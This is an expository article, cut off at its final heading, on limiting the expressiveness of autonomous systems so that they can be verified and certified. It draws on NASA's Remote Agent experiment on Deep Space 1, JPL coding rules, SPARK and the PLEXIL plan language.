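# Limiting an autonomous system's expressiveness to keep it certifiable

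## What it means to restrict an autonomous system, and why it makes checking easier

In engineering, an autonomous system is a machine whose software chooses its own actions instead of carrying out a list that an operator has sent. Rovers that steer around rocks and aircraft computers that order a climb to avoid another aircraft are autonomous to a degree. So are AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling other programs and acting on the results. Engineers often deliberately limit what such software can represent, plan or do. They give up some capability so that somebody can check the remaining behaviour before a mission or a passenger depends on it.

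Designers restrict an autonomous system by reducing its expressiveness, the range of behaviours, models or plans that a language or design can represent. A thermostat has almost no expressiveness, while a general-purpose programming language can describe any computation a computer can perform. Most autonomous systems fall between these extremes, and their designers can partly choose where.

Autonomous software is harder to check than ordinary flight software. A conventional spacecraft runs sequences that operators send up, so a tester can plug into the command channel, feed in each sequence and compare the result with the expected one. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, explains why this method breaks down when the software makes its own decisions. The control loops close on board, so it is difficult to put the system into a chosen situation. The code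 holds responses to any combination of events that might arise, and the number of combinations multiplies with the size of the system. Several parts of the controller also run at once, and a small difference in scheduling can make the same inputs produce different behaviour, so a system that passes a test may fail it the next time. Remote Agent, an experimental controller that NASA flew in 1999, froze in flight because of a timing fault of this kind after a year of tests. Pecheur adds that a backup copy does not solve the problem, because software fails through design errors and the copy has the same ones.

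### Verification, validation and certification

Restricting an autonomous system mostly helps with verification, which means checking that the system meets its written specification. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Validation means checking that the specification and the system serve their intended purpose. Suppose a rover's specification forbids driving on slopes steeper than 20 degrees. An engineer can verify the software by proving that it never commands such a drive, but that proof doesn't show whether 20 degrees is a safe limit in loose sand, which is a matter for validation.

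Certification is an authority's formal acceptance, based on stated evidence, that a system may be used. For software in civil aircraft, the central document is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. According to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, the guidance in DO-178C consists of objectives for each stage of the software's life, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. The number of objectives depends on how bad a failure would be. According to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*, Level A software, whose failure could destroy the aircraft, has the most objectives, and Level E software has none. Some objectives require verification by someone other than the person who produced the item.

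Developers can use mathematical proof in this scheme under a supplement, DO-333, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises in *AC 20-115D* (2017). The previous edition of the standard already allowed formal methods, but according to *What is DO-178C?* by AdaCore, a company that sells proof tools, nobody agreed on how a proof related to the other objectives. The supplement addresses that. Developers can prove properties ranging from the absence of run-time errors to a module's full agreement with its formally specified requirements. None of this is strictly law. An earlier FAA circular recognising DO-178C carried a notice that it was neither mandatory nor a regulation, so a manufacturer can propose another route if it can persuade the regulator.

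Space agencies mostly accept their own software under internal standards. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and operates many of the agency's planetary spacecraft, has a standard for code written in C. The standard defines six levels of compliance and allows separate certification at each (JPL, 2009). A project that wants to break a mandatory rule must apply in writing for a waiver, and software experts from elsewhere in the laboratory judge the request. These experts are somewhat independent of the project, though they work for the same institution.

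### Counting states

The state space of a system is the set of all situations it can be in. Ten on/off variables give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states, and a tester could check them all in a morning. A hundred variables give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, states, and a machine checking a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

The number of paths through a program doubles with each independent two-way branch, so thirty branches in a row make about a billion paths. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give a similar example in lecture slides on logical reasoning, where thirty either-or statements about a set of equations leave a reasoner with about a billion systems of equations to solve. Parallel execution multiplies the possibilities further. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, any one of which might contain the fault.

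Model checking automatically searches a system's whole state space for violations of a specification. The checker starts from the initial states, applies every allowed transition, and records the states it has visited to avoid repeating them. If it reaches a forbidden state, it prints the steps that led there. It controls the scheduling of parallel parts, so it covers rare interleavings that a test run would reach only by chance. Pecheur put the capacity of the tools of the time at several million states, roughly the number that 22 on/off variables generate. Some checkers go much further by representing whole sets of states as logical formulas, but in the worst case the formulas grow exponentially too. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more variables.

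Restricting the system helps more than using a faster computer. Removing ten binary variables shrinks the search about a thousandfold on the same hardware, and cutting the connections between variables can do even more. If a designer splits a hundred variables into ten groups of ten that cannot influence one another, a checker can examine each group separately, covering 10,240 states in total instead of about 10³⁰. This works only for specifications that concern one group at a time, which is a limitation because many of the worst failures come from interactions.

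For software, the checker usually explores a model, which is a simplified description of the program. Pecheur found that producing this description took more labour and skill than running the search. The model has to be simple enough for the search to finish, but removing too much detail may also remove the fault. The software team for Curiosity, the rover that landed on Mars in 2012, worked closely with the designers of a critical data-management module to reduce its roughly 45,000 lines by hand to a model of about 1,600. In most cases the team's model checking found subtle timing flaws, which the team could then repair.

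### Questions that no algorithm can settle

With unbounded loops and unbounded memory, the state space is infinite, and no general algorithm can answer some questions about what a program will do. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to write a program that takes another program's text, predicts whether that other program would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite: it loops forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "loops". When run on its own text, this program would do the opposite of whatever the algorithm predicted, so the algorithm cannot exist.

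In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. One such question is whether a controller can ever order the thrusters to fire with the hatch open. Neither theorem applies to a real computer, because its memory is finite, but one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion states, far too many to check one by one.

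Both theorems rule out a single procedure that checks every program correctly, but they still allow proofs about particular programs. A checker is sound if it never accepts an unsafe program, and complete if it accepts every safe one. For unrestricted programs, no checker that always finishes can be both. An engineer can use a sound checker that rejects some safe programs, or can restrict the language until the question becomes decidable. In practice the two options often have the same effect, because programmers learn to write only what the tool will accept.

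### The same trade in reasoning, planning and scheduling

Besides executing code, autonomous systems draw conclusions from stored facts, search for plans and schedule activities. In each of these tasks, small additions to the language can greatly increase the computation needed to find a correct answer.

*A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) is the classic account of how restricting a language makes reasoning easier. It considers a system that stores sentences about the world and must work out whether another sentence follows from them. If the sentences can use all of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", no algorithm can always decide this. If they can only be rows in a database, the system can answer by looking up and counting. But a database can't leave details open. It can record that a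 course belongs to the mathematics department, but not that it belongs to mathematics or history without saying which. Levesque and Brachman write that expressive power determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid", and whatever is left unsaid creates cases that someone must work through later.

A clear example is a small language for describing types of thing, such as "a person whose every friend is a doctor". An algorithm can check whether one description necessarily covers another in time proportional to the square of their length. Adding one operator, which narrows a relation so that one can write "a person whose every *male* friend is a doctor", makes this check as hard as deciding whether one formula of propositional logic implies another. No known method for that problem avoids exponential time in the worst case. Although the language has no word for "or",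 the new operator is enough to express it.

Worst cases may be rare, and Levesque and Brachman grant that a theorem prover may do well on a wide range of questions, but they point out that nobody could characterise an average question. They imagine a robot that needs to find out whether it is raining before it acts and gets stuck on some logically awkward detail. Putting a time limit on the reasoner guarantees an answer, but nobody can specify in advance which answer it will be. That may be tolerable for a product that only has to work most of the time, but it is close to disqualifying for certification, because an authority wants evidence about what the system will do.

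Planning is hard even in a very simple language. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies one of the simplest planning languages. A situation is a list of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold after it. Deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete, which means a computer can do it with a modest amount of memory but, as far as anyone knows, may need exponential time. One reason is that with *n* conditions, the shortest plan may have roughly 2ⁿ steps. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions.

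To guarantee polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, Bylander had to restrict actions much further. Dropping preconditions altogether is enough, and so is allowing each action only one postcondition and no preconditions that require something to be false. Forbidding actions that undo anything is not enough, although it does keep plans from growing longer than the list of conditions. Few spacecraft fit within these limits, so a general planner can't be guaranteed to finish in time on every problem. Planning is still worth pursuing, because many planners run quickly on standard test problems, most of which are far easier than the worst case.

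A program can check a finished plan in this language by stepping through its actions, testing each precondition, and reporting whether the goal holds at the end. This takes time roughly proportional to the plan's length, even though finding a plan may be infeasible in the worst case. An engineer can therefore verify every plan the planner produces without verifying the planner itself.

Timing constraints are easy to check when they are joined only by "and", but hard when they can also include "or". *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) studies constraints on the gap between two events. In a simple temporal problem, as the paper calls it, each gap has one permitted interval, so that a ≤ X<sub>j</sub> − X<sub>i</sub> ≤ b, where X<sub>i</sub> and X<sub>j</sub> are the times of the events. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds a valid schedule for *n* events,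 or shows that none exists, in time proportional to n³. When none exists, some chain of constraints leads back to its starting event and requires that event to happen before itself.

Checking becomes harder when a gap can have two permitted intervals. In their example, John drives to work in 30 to 40 minutes or takes a bus, which needs at least 60. Fred drives in 20 to 30 minutes or shares a ride in 40 to 50. John left between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred arrived between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred set out. John cannot have taken the bus if Fred shared a ride. The bus would get John in at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred would have left no earlier than 7:50 and arrived at 8:30 or later. The other three combinations all work. Four cases are easy to check, but *e* constraints with *k* alternatives each produce kᵉ cases. Deciding whether any schedule exists is NP-hard even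 with two alternatives per gap, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Two fixed-length activities that must not overlap create this kind of choice, because the scheduler must decide which comes first.

### Where to put the restriction

Engineers can limit an autonomous system in four places: the programming language they write its software in, the operating envelope it may act within, the plan language that expresses its intended actions, and the model of the world it reasons from. A single system can combine several of these limits.

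JPL's coding rules are a good example of limiting the programming language. In *The Power of Ten*, Holzmann proposed ten rules for safety-critical C, few enough to remember and specific enough for a tool to check. One forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through others. Another requires every loop to have a fixed upper bound that a tool can trivially prove. A third forbids allocating new memory after start-up.

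Take a loop that walks along a linked list, a chain of records each of which points to the next. Written in the usual way, it runs until it reaches the end. If a fault has bent the chain into a ring there is no end, and the program hangs. To prove that this never happens, a tool would have to reason about every piece of code that ever touches the list. The bounded version looks like this:

```c
for (i = 0; i < 1000 && p != NULL; i++) {
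    p = p->next;
}
if (p != NULL) return ERROR;
```

Here the tool only has to check that the counter rises by one on each pass, that nothing else in the loop changes it, and that 1,000 is a constant. The shape of the list no longer matters. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program terminates, but under these restrictions the tool can work out a limit by multiplying loop bounds. If this loop contains a call to a function with its own loop of at most 50 passes, the inner body runs at most 50,000 times. Without recursion, no chain of calls can return to its starting point, so the tool can also find the longest chain and add up the memory it uses.

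The check is sound and deliberately incomplete. Holzmann counts a loop as a violation if the tool cannot prove its bound, even if the loop would always stop. For loops meant to run forever, such as the one that assigns processor time, the tool should be able to prove that they cannot end. Holzmann bans function pointers for the same reason, since they let a program decide which function to call while it is running and so can hide recursion from the tool.

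The rules have drawbacks. A list with 1,001 entries now produces an error, programmers must rewrite algorithms that are natural with recursion, and somebody has to decide before launch how much memory each task will need. A proof that a program terminates also doesn't show that its answer is right, since the program can stop promptly and return the wrong heading. Holzmann reported encouraging results from experimental use at JPL but gave no defect counts, so the case for the rules rests mainly on what they make provable. JPL adopted much of the set in its 2009 standard, where it wrote that mission-critical code "should not just be arguably, but trivially correct". It also added rules for parallel tasks, which the original ten did not cover. All of Curiosity's onboard flight software had to meet the 31 rules in the first four levels of that standard.

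A team at Vermont Technical College went further and avoided C where it could. In *The Use of SPARK in a Complex Spacecraft*, Brandon and Chapin describe flight software written in SPARK, a restricted dialect of the language Ada whose tools can prove that a program will never divide by zero, overflow a number or read outside an array. Their first satellite, built largely by undergraduates, worked for just over two years. The other eleven university satellites on the same launch were programmed in C, and eight of them never made contact. Brandon and Chapin credit SPARK for much of the difference, but comparing one satellite with eleven provides only weak evidence, and the teams surely differed in other ways.

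Their next project, a small lunar orbiter called Lunar IceCube, also had a limited operating envelope, the range of conditions and actions a system is allowed. To simplify the software and reduce testing, Brandon and Chapin left most flight decisions to controllers on the ground. The core of the program is a scheduler that plays back uploaded commands at the right times. The craft must act on its own just after release, when it has about 30 minutes to stop tumbling and turn its solar panels to the Sun before the battery runs out. At other times it cannot respond to a surprise between radio contacts, so there are no such responses to test.

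A plan language is a small language for writing an autonomous system's intended actions. Restricting it can make the system's choices easier to analyse. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) starts from an existing agent language in which, on every cycle, one function picks an event, another picks a plan for it and a third picks which plan to advance. The paper removes the choices of event and of which plan to advance, and lets every plan run if its trigger and conditions hold. The resulting behaviour fits a Markov chain, a model with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, which existing model checkers can handle directly. This result assumes that the probabilities of sensor readings and failed actions are available, which is a demanding assumption for a vehicle in an unfamiliar place.

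The remaining place to restrict the system is its model. A declarative model describes what is true of a system and how its parts behave, and general software uses that description to work out what to do. Designers can keep the model finite and write it in a language designed to be decidable. *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2016) applies this approach to a robot looking for a missing person on a grid with obstacles. The robot has no memory and keeps going to the farthest reachable point in view until the person appears. On a three-by-three grid, this rule leads it to the person in some layouts. In another, it reaches a far corner, finds that the farthest point in view is the one it came from, and moves back and forth between the two forever. A tester might well miss that layout, but because the model is finite, a search can cover every layout before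 anyone switches the robot on.

Such a search finds only what the model contains, so it will miss a real obstacle that nobody described. But unlike the other limits, this approach lets the software respond to combinations of faults that no programmer anticipated, because it derives its response from the model instead of looking it up. It also lets engineers inspect the model separately from the reasoning program that uses it.

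## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1: a spacecraft run from declarative models

In May 1999, NASA handed control of its probe Deep Space 1 to a program called Remote Agent. The agency had launched the probe in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including an ion engine. Remote Agent ran the probe for 29 hours from 17 May and for another six on 21 May, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

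Remote Agent took goals instead of a timed list of commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two for the flight: spend an hour a day calculating the spacecraft's orbit from pictures of asteroids, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. General reasoning programs used declarative models of the spacecraft to work out the rest, including when to turn it and what to do if a switch stuck.

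Remote Agent commanded the engine, the camera, the pointing system and a few power switches. Conventional flight software handled everything else and could shut Remote Agent down if a fault persisted. A single command from the ground could also shut it down.

### The planner, the executive and Livingstone

The planner-scheduler turned goals into a plan. Its model described each subsystem as a timeline of states and activities, with constraints between them. For example, each period of ion engine thrusting had to come directly between two periods of standby and fall within a period when the spacecraft pointed in a constant direction. Thrusting also added 2,416 watts to the power in use.

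When a goal required thrust, the planner put a thrusting period on the engine's timeline. To satisfy the constraint, it then added standby before and after, and constant pointing on the attitude timeline. Another constraint required a turn before constant pointing, so the planner added one and got its duration from the attitude-control software. If the result conflicted with another activity, such as aiming the camera at an asteroid for a picture, the planner went back to its last choice and tried another. The flight plans had 15 to 25 executable activities and about a hundred constraints. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on a quarter of a slow, radiation-hardened processor.

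The executive carried out the plan. It broke each activity into commands, ran several tasks at once and checked that the commands had worked. A task that needed the camera on would "lock" that property. If the camera then turned off, the executive interrupted the task and tried to turn the camera back on.

To find out what had gone wrong, the executive relied on Livingstone, a diagnosis program. A Livingstone model listed the modes each component could be in, normal or failed, and what should be observable in each. Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan, in *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give a model of a switch with an indicator lamp:

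| Mode | Lamp | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Must be dark | On, if commanded on; otherwise off |
| On | Must be lit | Off, if commanded off; otherwise on |
| Broken (probability 0.01) | Lit or dark | Broken |

Suppose the switch is off and the executive commands it to turn on, but the lamp stays dark. The switch can't be on, because the lamp would be lit, and it can't still be off, because a working switch would have turned on, so its mode must be "broken". The problem on Deep Space 1 was larger. The model had twelve switches with seven modes each, which gives about 14 billion combinations even before counting sensor failures. Livingstone therefore tried the most probable combinations first and discarded any that contradicted the readings. In one of the four failures simulated during the flight, it correctly traced the problem to a sensor rather than the device the sensor was measuring.

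Livingstone used the same model to search for the most efficient commands that would restore what the executive needed. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan from the planner. This happened on 17 May, when engineers simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. Remote Agent tried several times to turn the camera off, then made a new plan that left it on.

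These models were deliberately coarse. Monitoring software reduced each sensor reading to a label such as "low" or "high" before Livingstone received it. Livingstone could use the direction of the spacecraft's drift to infer which thruster had failed, but it couldn't calculate how well the spacecraft would fly without that thruster. Bernard and colleagues thought the trade-off worthwhile because engineers could write coarse models early in a project and rarely had to change them. Most components also had an "unknown" mode that was consistent with any behaviour, so Livingstone could report a failure that no one had foreseen, though it couldn't identify it.

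### Using one model to plan and to check

On an ordinary mission, engineers write flight rules, which are constraints that every command sequence must satisfy, and can check a finished sequence against them. In Remote Agent, the rules were instead part of the planner's model, and the planner used them to build plans. The rules were stored separately from the search program, so other programs could read them too.

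*Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes one such program, a plan checker that Feather and Smith built at JPL. It translated each of the planner's more than 200 constraints into a database query, then loaded a finished plan into the database and ran the queries. For example, one constraint required every idle segment in the engine's schedule to begin exactly when a thrust segment ended and to end exactly when another began. The query looked up each idle segment and searched for those two thrust segments. A typical plan took about two minutes to check, and Feather and Smith checked thousands of test cases this way.

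The testers soon wanted more detail than a pass or a fail. A plan with no thrusting satisfies every constraint on thrusting, so a pass may mean that nothing relevant happened. The checker therefore reported these empty passes separately, and for other passes it listed the activities that satisfied each constraint. It also flagged constraints that ran past the end of a plan and so depended on the next one.

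A checker generated from the planner's own model can catch a planner that breaks its constraints, but it can't find a constraint that is missing or wrong, since both programs would accept the same bad plan. The team therefore needed another source for the plan requirements. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) reports that spacecraft engineers first reviewed the requirements in English, and the testers then expressed them in first-order logic and had a program check the plans against them. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) also distinguishes the checks that came from the planner's model from a second set generated from flight rules.

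Ideally, the team would have proved that the model could never produce a plan that broke a requirement. Smith and colleagues thought such proofs were possible for some requirements but that the problem was almost certainly undecidable in general, so they relied on testing. They described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the start time and the length of a turn, and generated cases that covered every pair of the chosen values. Even with automation, 289 cases took six work-weeks to run and analyse, largely because people had to interpret the results.

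### Where the planner was hard to predict

A planner can also fail by not finding a plan in time, and this proved the harder problem. From January 1999, after formal testing had ended, the team found a series of cases in which the planner worked correctly but kept backtracking until its time ran out. One ordinary cause was that the testers had assumed turns took at most 20 minutes, while real ones could take more than an hour. Another was that the project had cut the main scenario from six days to two, which removed the slack that had let the planner work with little backtracking.

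One failure depended on the combination of three quantities: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next window for taking pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. Tests that cover every pair of values can easily miss a fault that only a combination of three triggers. Nobody could have found it by reading the constraints one at a time either, because each was reasonable by itself.

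With little time left, the team concentrated on when the planner might have to replan. A fault could force a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. Using their knowledge of the model, the testers found 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change, and wrote 88 test cases for times at, near and between them. These exposed two more bugs. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, estimates that the planner would still fail at about 0.5 per cent of start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days.

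The risk was acceptable for this experiment. The spacecraft could wait in standby indefinitely, so a missing plan would cause a delay but not the loss of the probe. The team also wrote a procedure for that case. A spacecraft about to enter orbit around a planet can't wait. Bernard and colleagues judged the planner unsuitable for situations that needed a response within seconds or a few minutes.

### Model-checking the fault models

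Livingstone's models were easier to analyse. Simmons and colleagues wrote a program that translated them into the input language of SMV, a model checker that represents sets of states as logical formulas. In the translation, the switch's mode becomes a variable, and each row of the table becomes a rule about that variable's next value. For example, a switch that is off and receives the command "on" must next be either on or broken.

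The translation could be this direct because the modelling language was limited. A Livingstone model is a set of components that each have finitely many modes and change modes in step. Pecheur notes that a model checker can usually search such a model without further simplification, whereas ordinary program code must be simplified first. Engineers could request standard checks without learning SMV's notation. One tested whether exactly one transition applied in each situation, since two would put a component in two modes at once and none would leave its next mode undefined. Another tested whether the component could reach every mode.

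The model for Deep Space 1 ran to several thousand lines. SMV found several bugs in it, all minor, after the team had tested it extensively. When Simmons and colleagues applied the method to models of two mobile robots that had received much less testing, it found significant errors, including contradictory constraints and modes that the robot could never enter. This suggests that the method is most useful early, before months of testing.

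Researchers at NASA Ames tried the same approach on the planner's language. They translated a small robot model by hand for three model checkers. SMV checked it in 0.05 seconds, while the other two each took about 30 seconds. Model checking found flaws that testing had missed. But the translation left out all timing information, a serious omission because the planner's constraints are mostly about what must happen before, during or after something else.

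Checking a model also doesn't show that the reasoning program will use it successfully. Pecheur pointed out that a planner may fail to find a plan that exists, and that Livingstone may lack the sensor readings to tell two faults apart. He considered it infeasible to model-check the reasoning program and its model together because the data structures were too large.

### The executive and the fault in flight

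The executive was ordinary parallel code. The team wrote it in Lisp, a general-purpose programming language, with many tasks running at once. Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001), in *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, describe its bottom layer as a domain-specific language, called ESL. But ESL consisted of macros inside Lisp, so it made tasks easier to write without taking away anything that Lisp could do. (PLEXIL, a later NASA plan language, does restrict this layer.)

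In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, a group at NASA Ames checked part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker for parallel programs. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they concentrated on the table of locked properties and reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and properties. Translating and simplifying the code by hand took about 12 person-weeks. The verification took another week, and each search took at most 20 seconds.

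The Ames group checked two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked property fails, every task that depends on it must stop. SPIN found five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The developers said testing would probably not have found these errors. The group had not proved that its simplified model kept every fault in the original program, so the original could have contained others.

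One of the errors was in a background task that slept until something changed. In outline, it did this:

```
if nothing has changed since the last check:
    wait for the next change
```

Suppose nothing has changed when the task runs the first line. Before it reaches the second, another task runs and signals a change. The first task then goes to sleep waiting for a signal that has already passed. The Ames group suggested putting both lines in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt. According to Pecheur, the developers fixed the errors.

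At about 7 a.m. on 18 May 1999, controllers noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were working normally. By late afternoon the team had found that two of the executive's threads were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, because one had missed a signal between checking for it and going to sleep. It was the same error as in 1997, in a different part of the program. Programmers had written that part after the SPIN study ended, and no one had model-checked it.

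By JPL's count, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing it freeze. If every run had the same independent chance of freezing, 3,000 clean runs would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance was below about one in a thousand. The runs also weren't a fair sample of flight conditions, because scheduling depends on the processor, the operating system and whatever else is running.

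After the freeze, the Ames group tested whether it could find the fault without being told where it was. Its members got the source code on a Friday. Some of them read it and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others modelled the core of these in Java and ran the model through a translator to SPIN, which reported the deadlock by Sunday morning. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that people on both sides recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search a great deal. The test shows that model checking could confirm a suspicion quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the method would have found the fault in the whole program before launch. The group had neither the assignment nor the staff to check the whole program.

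The programmers wrote a fix the same day, but the team decided not to send it because there had not been time to test it properly. Overnight, the team designed a six-hour scenario, which it ran on the Friday with the faulty code still on board. Managers thought another freeze was very unlikely in such a short run, and the team had a procedure ready in case one happened. During the run, a missing sensor message caused Remote Agent to estimate the engine's state incorrectly. The error was harmless, and the experiment met its remaining objectives.

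Managers had made the same choice repeatedly before the flight. From January 1999, a review board considered every proposed change to Remote Agent and rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. Each correction would have meant repeating tests, and there was no time for that. The board often preferred to keep a known bug and restrict the scenario so that the bug wouldn't matter.

### Why few missions adopted the full design

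Remote Agent showed that a spacecraft could plan its own activities, diagnose faults and recover from them, at a total cost of about $8 million from 1995. Bernard and colleagues report that most of its models stayed valid throughout the project and that late changes to Livingstone's models were rare. But the full design did not catch on. Chien surveys the main autonomy software flown in space over the next two decades, and none of the later missions he describes used all three parts of Remote Agent together.

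No single reason accounts for this, but Bernard and colleagues described several obstacles. They had no method for describing what Remote Agent would do in a new situation, so they couldn't state precisely where its behaviour was guaranteed to be correct. Only one or two people on the team could write the file of mission goals. Different specialists built a separate model for each of the three programs, so an engineer who wanted to know how Remote Agent operated the camera had to ask three people. Even small model changes needed careful testing, because different parts of a model could rest on conflicting assumptions.

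Operators were also uneasy about a planner whose behaviour they couldn't fully predict, and during the flight the developers felt the same. Shortly after the start, the planner's search took a different path than it had on the ground. It produced a good plan, and the team later found that the spacecraft had a different file of target asteroids. Bernard and colleagues admit that their alarm was "a surprising mirror of the objections of the critics of autonomy".

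Remote Agent began as part of Deep Space 1's main autonomy software, but in March 1997 the project switched to flight software based on that of the Mars Pathfinder lander and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. This limited the damage a failure could do, but also how much the project could learn from the flight, since the scenarios were short and the important faults were simulated.

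Some of Remote Agent's ideas were used for longer on Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite whose autonomy software chose new pictures based on what it found in earlier ones. That software ran the satellite's main operations from 2004 to 2017, with a different planner and executive from Remote Agent's. A later version of Livingstone flew on the satellite, but only as an experiment. The developers still generated checks from the planner's model, using a program that converted its descriptions of activities and resources into limits the executive could enforce while a plan was running.

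## PLEXIL and a satellite command checker: small languages for plans and commands

Remote Agent's executive, the program that carried out its plans, was ordinary Lisp code, and the group that model-checked part of it first had to simplify that part by hand. A few years later NASA designed a much smaller language for the same job. A plan in PLEXIL, the Plan Execution Interchange Language, specifies what a spacecraft or robot should do and under which conditions, and an executive carries it out. In *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL)*, Estlin, Jónsson and colleagues (2006) wanted one language that many planners could write, because teams usually built each executive around a particular planner and could not reuse either one. They also wanted the language's core to be small and uniform so that tools could analyse the plans.

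### A plan as a tree of nodes

A PLEXIL plan is a tree. Its leaf nodes perform actions, such as sending a command or setting a variable. The nodes above them group other nodes and activate them in parallel. Every node has conditions that determine when it starts, ends, repeats or can be skipped. It can also have conditions that must hold before, during or after it runs, and the node fails if one of these is false. A condition the plan's author leaves out takes a default value. The default start condition is "true", so the node runs as soon as its parent does.

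The core language has no "if", no "while" and no "do this, then that". Authors can write all three, but a translator turns them into core nodes. For "A, then B", for example, B needs a start condition that A has finished. An analysis tool therefore has to deal with only about half a dozen kinds of node. In *A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL* (2007), Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu needed 38 rules to define how a single node can behave. One of their example plans drives a rover and takes pictures. In outline:

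```
SafeDrive:  pictures = 0
            repeat while no wheel is stuck
   OneMeter:  drive one metre
   TakePic:   start once OneMeter has finished and pictures < 10
              take a picture
   Counter:   start once TakePic has finished
              add 1 to pictures
```

SafeDrive begins executing, and in the next step its three children move from "inactive" to "waiting" together. OneMeter has no start condition of its own, so it starts and sends the drive command. The other two stay in "waiting". Nothing more can change until something happens outside the plan, so the executive waits.

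When the rover acknowledges the command, OneMeter finishes. This makes TakePic's start condition true, so TakePic sends the command to take a picture. TakePic finishes at the next acknowledgement, and this lets Counter set the number of pictures to 1 and finish too. All three children are now done, so the executive checks the wheels and, if none is stuck, starts another pass.

This plan has a flaw that is easy to miss. Under the default rule in *PLEXIL Semantics* (2021), part of the project's manual, a group ends only when all its children have finished. On the eleventh pass the count has reached 10, so TakePic never starts. The rover drives one more metre and then waits forever. *Analysis and Testing of PLEXIL Plans* (Biatek, Whalen and colleagues, 2014) uses a later version of SafeDrive that adds a condition to end the plan at ten pictures.

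PLEXIL nodes that can act at the same moment do so in the same step. If one node sets *x* to the value of *y* while another sets *y* to the value of *x*, both read the old values, so the variables swap. In an ordinary program, whichever ran first would overwrite the value the other needed, and both variables would end up equal. If two PLEXIL nodes write to the same variable in one step, only the write from the higher-priority node takes effect, and if their priorities are equal, neither does. Remote Agent froze because of the order in which two threads happened to run. The processor's scheduling does not affect results inside a PLEXIL plan in this way, although the executive is ordinary software and could still contain such a fault.

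### What the proofs cover

Dowek and colleagues wrote out PLEXIL's rules in PVS, a theorem prover that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their main result is that the language is deterministic. If two runs of a plan receive the same sequence of readings from the outside world, they will be in the same state after the same number of steps. Engineers can therefore record the readings during a mission and replay them on the ground to reproduce exactly what the plan did in flight. Pecheur had pointed out that tests of parallel software often can't be repeated like this.

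But nobody knows the readings in advance. The theorem guarantees one outcome for each possible sequence of readings, and there may be far too many sequences to try. It also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. SafeDrive, for example, is deterministic, but it would stall on the eleventh pass every time.

Some of the other results came with conditions. For example, two plans that share no names behave together exactly as they do separately, but only if the executive's test for a new outside event doesn't depend on which plan is running. The actual executive ignored changes in variables that the plan never mentions to save work, so the proof did not cover it. *PLEXIL Semantics* also warns that when several nodes can run in the same cycle, their order is unspecified. An author who needs the camera cover open before the camera switches on has to write that order into the plan.

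PVS could not be used to prove that every plan finishes responding to an event, because some plans never do. The executive processes all the consequences of one event before it starts on the next. If a node keeps adding 1 to a counter while the counter is at least zero, the consequences never end, so the executive never reaches the next event. Holzmann's rules for C prevent this by requiring a fixed limit on every loop, but PLEXIL has no such requirement.

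Dowek and colleagues described versions of PLEXIL in which every cycle must end, for instance by capping the number of repeats. The drawback is that a plan may still be responding to one event when the next arrives. They report that the PLEXIL team debated this choice intensely.

PLEXIL has a small core, but it can express any computation. Turing's halting result therefore implies that no tool can decide for every plan whether it will finish. The 2006 definition included a special outcome for nodes caught in an infinite loop, but the current manual does not list it.

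### Checking one plan at a time

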